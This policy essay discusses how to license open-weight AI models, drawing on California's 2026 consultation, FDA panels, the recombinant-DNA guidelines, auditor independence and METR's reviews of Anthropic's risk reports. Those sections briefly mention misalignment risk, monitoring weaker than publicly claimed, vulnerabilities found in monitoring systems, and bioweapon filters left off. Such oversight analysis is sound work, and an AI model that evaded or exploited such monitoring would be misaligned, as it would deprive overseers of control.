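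The state began its second consultation after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which told the state's Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and deliver recommendations by 16 November. Kuang notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before. The governor's office named the experts on 23 September in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026), which left them less than eight weeks, compared with the roughly nine months the first group had taken. The order did not require a public draft.

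The agency wrote the resulting report. Four outside experts advised it, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the federal AI safety institute. The agency also consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services. The governor's publicity put the experts first, so it is easy to miss that they were advisers and not the writers. It makes sense for the agency to write the report, since it answers to an elected governor and its advisers do not, but readers cannot assume that each adviser agrees with every proposal.

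The proposals go well beyond the 2025 report. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists required standards, mandatory independent oversight, shutdown protocols, transparency about automated AI research, and the power to cap its most dangerous forms. That research includes recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more capable AI with little human help. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that state officials could order the immediate shutdown of a system they considered dangerous.

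That list does not include licensing or open weights, and neither do the four questions in the executive order. Those questions concerned placing verification organisations inside laboratories, having outsiders check companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of incidents that companies must report.

The kill switch could still matter a great deal for open models. The order describes a switch that an outside body would continually verify, which is impossible for published weights. If California required one for every frontier model, no developer could lawfully publish the weights of a covered model, however harmless. That would be stricter than a licence, and it could happen without anyone having weighed the drawbacks. Few existing open models reach the state's compute threshold, but Kimi K3's successors may well reach it. Legislators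 could avoid the problem by requiring a switch only while a developer hosts the model, and deciding separately when developers may publish weights.

The order's wording made such an oversight more likely, because advisers who have eight weeks to answer a narrow question usually don't look beyond it. The question covered "technical feasibility and potential efficacy", which corresponds to the suitability step of the proportionality test, but not whether a lighter rule would work as well or who would bear the cost.

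The report's supporters want quick action. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that the auditing non-profit AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on legislation from January, which leaves time for public hearings on how the proposals should treat open weights.

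Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the problem both groups faced as an evidence dilemma. Rules made too early may entrench bad policies, while rules made too late leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a partial answer because it makes companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use in later laws. For open weights, that works only if the evidence against a release arrives before the model is released.

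Their report also discloses its contributors' later jobs. Cuéllar, who helped to lead the 2025 group, is now at Anthropic, and an outside adviser to the report is at OpenAI. One author has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services. Marta Ziosi had earlier been a vice-chair of the European code. So few people know both AI and public policy that the same names recur across governments, companies and charities. There is no evidence that their later jobs influenced the drafting, but the public has no way to check.

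Funding creates a similar difficulty. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the researcher Dan Hendrycks as saying that numerous safety groups privately agreed with a statement criticising Anthropic but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed it. Hendrycks did not name the groups, so the claim is hard to check. A licensing law could at least require drafters to declare their income and funders, and to wait a year before joining a company covered by the rules. A longer wait might leave the government with few willing experts.

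### What has changed since the 2024 federal report

The best-known official US study of open weights is NTIA's July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which President Biden had requested in an executive order the year before. NTIA consulted the public and judged open models by their marginal risk. It advised against restrictions at the time but did not rule out later ones. It wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against set benchmarks, and act if the risks became serious enough.

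Much of what NTIA relied on is now out of date. Open models have moved closer to the frontier, and a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* noted that this was changing the risks. Both open and closed models can now carry out long attacks on simulated networks, which none could do in 2024. The strongest open models are also Chinese, so an American restriction would now withhold fewer of the best open models.

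The government has followed only part of the advice. CAISI tests the leading open models soon after they are released, which is close to the monitoring NTIA recommended. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and no agency has published the level of ability at which it would restrict an open model.

NTIA's conclusion was reasonable at the time and explicitly provisional. Citing it today as an official finding that open weights are safe is a misuse. Its method holds up better than its conclusion, and a new report examining the same questions for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro would be more useful than another argument about the old one.

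### Whether negotiating the rules saves time

American law also lets an agency bring the affected parties together to write a rule. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, the agency forms a committee, normally of up to 25 people, representing companies, campaigners, states and the agency itself. A neutral facilitator helps them look for a text everyone can accept. The agency then usually proposes that text and invites public comment, as it would for any other rule. Supporters expected this process to be quicker and lead to fewer lawsuits, because the people most likely to sue would already have agreed.

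In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) tested the claims that negotiating federal rules saves time and reduces litigation, looking mainly at rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA's negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, against about three years for its other rules. Opponents challenged six of the twelve negotiated rules in court, compared with roughly a quarter of all the agency's significant rules. On these figures, negotiation saved very little time and did not reduce litigation.

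Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped to develop the method, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese had counted delays unrelated to the negotiations and had treated minor or quickly settled lawsuits as equal to serious ones. Coglianese answered that excluding inconvenient cases from only one side would bias the comparison. Twelve rules are too few to settle the matter, and agencies did not choose them at random. They may have negotiated the rules that they expected to be easy, which would make the method look better than it is, or those most likely to end in court, which would make it look worse.

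Langbein and Kerwin (2000) interviewed participants in eight negotiated and six ordinary EPA rulemakings. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied with the process and the result, and reported learning more. That learning would be useful in AI licensing, where officials depend on companies for information. But participants can be satisfied with a bad rule, since the people it burdens may not have taken part.

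Many of the people affected by rules for open-weight models would be absent from a committee drafting them. Large developers can send a lawyer to meetings for a year, while a small hospital that runs a downloaded model may never hear of them. Requiring unanimity also gives each committee member a veto and a reason to be vague about the hardest question, which is how much risk to accept. The European approach seems better suited to licensing tests. Independent chairs consult everyone but write the text themselves, so no single company can block it. Drafting still took more than nine months, about the time it takes for two generations of open models to come out.

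### The recombinant-DNA guidelines

Biologists faced a comparable problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Nobody knew whether a gene from a tumour virus could turn a common gut bacterium into a cause of cancer. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on principles for resuming them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976.

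The guidelines sorted experiments into tiers by estimated danger. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory whose staff followed good practice, to P4, a sealed building of the kind used for the deadliest viruses. For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned some experiments, such as copying the genes for the most powerful toxins.

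The experts had set the tiers largely by guesswork and tested them afterwards. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to start an epidemic, whatever DNA it carried. In a P4 laboratory, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. NIH relaxed the guidelines in late 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

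Non-scientists also made some of the decisions. When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted such work and appointed a panel of residents without specialist training. They questioned experts from both sides for months, then recommended letting the research continue with some extra safeguards. The residents needed experts to estimate how infectious a bacterium was, but they were entitled to decide how much risk their city would accept once they had heard the estimates. NIH later added more members from outside science to its advisory committee.

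A licensing office could likewise set provisional tiers, commission experiments to test the most doubtful assumptions, and revise the tiers on fixed dates. Worst-case fine-tuning is the nearest equivalent of the mouse experiment, because both create the thing people fear under secure conditions to find out how dangerous it is.

The analogy fails mainly because NIH could reverse a mistake. If the mouse experiment had shown a danger, laboratories could have destroyed their cultures and returned to stricter containment. Officials who lower the tier for a type of open-weight model cannot take back the models that developers publish under the new rule.

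Evidence also accumulates more slowly for AI. Biologists kept using the same strain of bacteria, so each reassuring result applied to later experiments. A reassuring test of Kimi K3 in July was weak evidence about the safety of Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. The guidelines also dealt with accidents, and the organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda, whereas a licence for weights is meant mostly to stop people who intend harm and would ignore containment rules.

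NIH could also withdraw laboratories' grants, which gave it leverage that no AI regulator has. Moonshot AI and Z.ai, for example, do not depend on American grants. American companies that received no NIH grants mostly followed the guidelines anyway.

Starting with strict rules and relaxing them later would therefore suit hosted access, which a developer can widen and later narrow again. For published weights, officials could start with strict rules only for abilities that no downloadable model already has. They would also need stronger evidence than NIH did before relaxing the rules, including tests on the model the developer wants to publish.

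## Outside experts as reviewers of models and of the regime

The experts who draft tests and tiers finish their work before the first application arrives. After that, outsiders can vote on applications, run the tests, alert officials to models they have overlooked, or periodically review whether the regime still makes sense. Whichever role outsiders take, regulators usually keep the final decision.

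| Role | What the experts receive | What they produce | Does it bind the regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | The application, the officials' analysis and public comments | A vote on set questions, with reasons | No |
| Accredited private tester | The weights, the developer's records and a public standard | A test report | Only if the law makes a pass a condition of release |
| Standing scientific panel | Research, incident reports and its own findings | A reasoned alert about a model | No, though it can prompt an investigation |
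| Review of the regime | Past decisions, incidents, costs and mistakes | Proposed changes to triggers, tests and tiers | No, unless a rule lapses without renewal |

### Votes on applications

The best-studied advisory panels are the ones the FDA consults about new drugs. When an application is difficult, the agency can call a committee made up mostly of doctors and statisticians. Members read papers from the company and the agency's staff, question both at a public meeting, hear from patients and others, and vote on questions the agency has written. The agency then makes its own decision.

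The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually agrees with its advisory committees. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared committee votes from 2008 to 2015 with what the agency did next and found that it departed from 22% of the recommendations. In about three-quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than its committee. Daval and colleagues (2023) studied drug votes from 2010 to 2021 and found departures in only 12% of cases, in most of which the agency was more lenient. It approved 97% of the drugs that committees supported but turned down only 67% of those they opposed. The results may differ partly because Daval and colleagues included later decisions, so a drug that the agency first refused and then approved counted as an approval.

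The best-known case of the agency departing from its committee's advice is aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In 2020 no committee member accepted the company's main trial as sufficient evidence that the drug worked, but the agency approved it the following year, and three members resigned. The company stopped selling the drug in 2024. A developer that had published a model's weights could not withdraw the model in the same way.

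A licensing law should therefore be most careful about approvals that go against a panel's advice. If a panel opposed three models a year and officials overruled it as often as the FDA overrules its panels, one of the three would be released. Officials might have good reasons, so the vote need not be binding. The law could instead require them to publish their reasons when they grant a license, so that another agency can still go to court during the short wait before the model is released.

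The panel should vote on questions of fact, such as whether a capable attacker could make the model exceed the legal limit and whether people can already download something equally dangerous. American advisory committees must normally announce a meeting 15 days ahead, which fits easily within a 90-day review but takes up half of a 30-day one.

An agency can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. Drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. The law could require officials to consult the panel on every model whose test score falls within the safety margin, and let staff decide the clear cases.

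### Private testers and the December deadline

Two of the three bills before Congress rely on government-approved private testers, called independent verification organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a more detailed version of this approach, from a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they examine could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to halt the release.

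Under that draft, the evaluator's report is not binding and can at most lead to a court case. The danger must also be foreseeable and imminent, which would be hard to show for open weights that nobody has altered yet. The 72-hour rule is useful for open weights only if the developer has to wait at least that long before publishing.

The White House has begun to use private auditors without waiting for a law. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a four-point safety agreement that relies on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December, the companies and a White House task force agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls.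 By 31 January, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the agreement as "nonbinding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no set date by which to finish. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract on December 31.

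These audits also seem better suited to hosted models. An auditor could confirm, without fine-tuning the model, that Meta or Nvidia had followed its own release procedure. The Chinese companies that publish the strongest open weights have not signed. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants a law that would put independent monitors inside "all companies, not simply those who agree to do so". That would cover more American developers but would be hard to apply to Chinese companies.

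### What access allowed METR to conclude

An outside reviewer's conclusions depend on what the company lets them see and publish. This autumn METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed two sections of the same Anthropic risk report on very different terms.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them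 to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The outside experts examined only one part of the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a different part as more serious. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against requests for help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges. A review can miss a company's weakest point because it covers something else, so a licensing law should set the scope of the review instead of leaving it to the applicant.

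In November METR had access to much more information but could publish less of it. After studying a private version of the risk report and a large amount of internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

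Readers have to take METR's word for much of that assessment, but they still learned from it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's report. The public version put the acceleration in Anthropic's research below a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk was low but considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

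A licensing office also has to distinguish a dangerous model from an application that fails to show the model is safe. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not establish its claim of very low risk. Among other problems, the report had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the claim because of evidence from elsewhere. An office that received such an application should ask for better evidence before it considers refusing the license.

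A tester for a licensing office would need better terms than METR had with Anthropic. Developers could remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but they should have no veto over the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted similar terms. The companies had no right to approve what METR published, though METR did not design the pilot to hold them firmly to account.

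Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. The proposal would apply to Cotra's own employer, METR.

Open weights make it unusually practical to check a tester's work. A tester can publish its methods and results when the weights come out, leaving out anything that would help an attacker, and other laboratories can repeat the tests. This would expose a careless tester, though too late to do anything about that model.

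### Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts can send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office. It can do so if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must identify a contact at the company and explain the facts and reasons behind it. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and eventually restrict it, but the panel cannot require it to take any of these steps.

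DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be an obvious subject for an alert, because outsiders cannot tell whether its training compute exceeds the Act's threshold. No alert seems to have become public. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules only since August 2026. The article that creates the alerts also does not require anyone to publish them, so outsiders might not hear of one.

Outside scientists usually cannot examine an open-weight model before its release, so most alerts would come too late to stop it. But a panel can investigate models whose developers never apply for a licence, including foreign ones. It could also warn officials about a hosted model before the developer publishes its weights. A licensing law could make alerts more useful by requiring officials to answer each one publicly within a few weeks, even if they decide to do nothing.

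### When the company pays the reviewer

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing its accounts and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after it turned out to have hidden large debts. An AI tester that hopes for repeat business would have a similar reason to avoid upsetting the developer that hires it, even if its fee did not depend on the result.

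Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the true figure was 59%. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. Auditors working under these rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, nobody knows which mattered most, so a licensing regime would be wise to copy them all.

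At $1.3 million to $10 million per full test, a common fund to test 15 models a year would need about $20 million to $150 million annually. The office could collect this through fees that rise with a developer's revenue, which would also help small companies.

Financial auditing suggests a less demanding remedy. After Enron, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors' work, although companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with others whose governments kept its inspectors out. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. Inspecting AI testers' work might therefore be a reasonable start while there are too few testers to assign at random.

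METR is funded by donations and avoids direct payment from AI companies, though they provide access and tokens (free use of their models) for its work. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that the tokens are worth millions of dollars and that, as METR acknowledges, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

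METR provides some check on Anthropic, because it has repeatedly criticised the company's evidence in public, though the objection to calling it an independent auditor is fair. Gyges has a stronger argument about authority, which is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Anthropic agrees in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A law could also bar a developer from dismissing its evaluator before the review is complete.

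### When the company chooses the reviewer

Competition makes lenient testing more likely. Bennett and colleagues (2013) studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Several private bodies competing to test a handful of AI developers would face the same pressure.

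A developer can gain from choosing which test results to submit, even if every tester is honest. In the earlier hacking example, a model that scored below 31% would clearly pass. Suppose a model's true score is 34% and test results vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single test gives it a 27% chance of scoring below 31%. If the developer commissions five independent tests and submits only the most favourable result, the chance rises to 80%.

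Random assignment would prevent this. Without it, the office could require developers to register each test before it starts and to submit every result. Medicine offers some evidence that registration works. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease and similar conditions, and found that 17 of the 30 published before 2000 showed a significant benefit. After researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 trials showed one. The treatments already available by then may also have been harder to improve on, but the drop is so large that selective reporting in the earlier trials probably explains part of it.

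### Too few people and secret evidence

METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. If all six companies that signed the September agreement wanted a team that size, they would need 36 people, roughly METR's entire staff. Money is probably not the main obstacle, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

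Small teams can find many flaws. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A licensing office that received 15 applications a year and put five people on each for three months would need about 19 full-time reviewers. The difficulty would be recruiting reviewers who understand virology, hacking or fine-tuning and will accept a government salary.

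The FDA faced a similar shortage, and in 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees. Carpenter and colleagues (2003) found that reviews became faster mainly because the agency had more staff, whether fees or taxes paid for them. An AI office could fund higher salaries in the same way. It could also use standard tests that less specialised staff can repeat, and save its experts for the doubtful cases. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

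Secrecy further reduces the number of available reviewers, because some evidence about attackers is classified. A top-secret clearance in the United States can take most of a year, longer than the whole review, so the office should get a pool of outside experts cleared before it needs them.

JASON, a group made up mostly of academic scientists with security clearances, has advised the American government on defence since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed secret research on how the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons age. It found that most types would last at least a century, much longer than officials had previously estimated. The government released an unclassified summary of the review, which weakened the case for building a large new factory to make replacements.

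Cleared reviewers can also tell the public whether the secrecy is justified. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the full report and assessed what Anthropic had removed from the public version. A licensing panel could do the same when officials keep part of a refusal secret. The developer would still need someone to contest the hidden evidence. In British courts, cleared lawyers called special advocates can see the secret material and argue the excluded person's case.

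### Experts who have taken sides

Many experts on open-weight models have publicly supported or opposed them. Financial ties are easier to deal with than convictions, because reviewers can declare them. Pham-Kanter (2014) found that FDA committee members with financial ties only to the company under review were more likely to vote for its drug. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias.

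This suggests excluding anyone who works for or advises only the applicant, and allowing people with ties across the industry to take part if they disclose them. Excluding everyone with any tie would worsen the shortage of reviewers.

A reviewer who opposes all open releases will lean against every application, however broad their experience. Excluding people with strong views would leave out many who know the subject best, so a panel could instead include known supporters and opponents of openness in similar numbers. American law already requires official advisory committees to be fairly balanced in the viewpoints they represent.

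If officials collected members' predictions before each trial, poor prediction records would show over a few years which members let their views distort their judgement. The FDA adopted simultaneous voting in the late 2000s so that early votes would not influence later ones, and an AI panel should do the same.

### Who should have a seat

FDA committees also show how to include interested groups without giving them control. An industry representative normally takes part without a vote, while a consumer representative usually votes. The table adapts this arrangement to an advisory panel and to a separate body that reviews the regime. Specialists in biology, security and machine learning hold eight of the panel's 11 votes. The numbers are illustrative.

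| Group | Panel on applications | Review of the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Open-model developers | One seat without a vote | One vote |
| Defenders, such as software maintainers, hospital security staff and vaccine makers | Two votes | Two votes |
| Affected groups, including hospitals, small firms, researchers and patients | One vote | Three votes |

Open-model developers know how people adapt weights and can warn the panel when a proposed condition is impossible to meet. They should not vote on applications because the applicant is usually a competitor or an ally. Developers of closed models should not vote either, and their conflict of interest is stronger because they gain customers when officials refuse to license an open model.

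Defenders can say how long they need to repair software or prepare a vaccine, which often determines whether a delay is worthwhile. A company that sells security services may profit from exaggerating the danger, so at least one of the two seats should go to a hospital or a volunteer software project.

Affected groups have fewer votes on individual applications, which depend mostly on technical facts, than in the review of the regime, where the members decide what to recommend about acceptable risk. Small organisations would need to be paid for their time, or the seats would go to large associations that can afford to send someone.

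### Reopening the tiers

The people who run a regime are badly placed to judge whether it is still needed. Britain appoints an outside lawyer as the independent reviewer of its terrorism laws. The reviewer can see secret material, and ministers must put the reviewer's reports before Parliament. California's law on frontier models requires a state department to reassess, every year from January 2027, how the law defines the models and developers it covers. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature decides whether to make them.

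A yearly review is too slow for hacking, where open models catch up with closed ones within months. A licensing office could review its hacking tiers every six months and its biology tiers every year. Fixed dates stop officials from putting off an awkward review, but a dangerous model or a new method of attack may appear the week after a review ends. Some events should therefore trigger an immediate review of a tier.

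| Event | What officials would reconsider |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes weights as dangerous as those of a refused model | The refusal |
| A new fine-tuning method gains more than the safety margin allows for | The margin and all pending applications |
| A laboratory trial finds that AI helps novices much more, or much less, than expected | The boundaries between biology tiers |
| An open-weight model contributes to a serious attack | The tier for similar models that are still private |
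| A repeat test contradicts a private tester's result by more than chance would explain | That tester's accreditation and pending reports |
| Defenders finish repairing the flaws that a model can exploit | Whether the model can move down a tier |

None of these events should change a tier automatically, because an incident can look worse in its first week than it turns out to be. Officials could pause the affected applications for up to 30 days while they investigate. Developers should be able to request a review too, since officials have less reason to look for evidence that a rule has become too strict.

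An expiry date puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the rule. If officials had to renew the licence requirement for hacking models every year with fresh evidence, it would lapse once similar models were freely available. Individual refusals could expire after six months unless officials showed that releasing the weights would still add significant danger.

Expiry can also end a rule that is still needed. The American government's programme for protecting chemical plants against terrorism lapsed in July 2023, after one senator blocked a quick vote to extend it. Officials lost the power to inspect about 3,200 high-risk sites, though Congress had not decided that those sites were safe.

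To reduce this danger, a licensing law could move models in the licence tier to the notify-and-test tier when the licence tier lapses. Officials would lose their veto but would still learn of models before their release. For biology, where even a short gap could allow the release of a dangerous model, the law could extend the licence requirement once, for 90 days, if the review was late.
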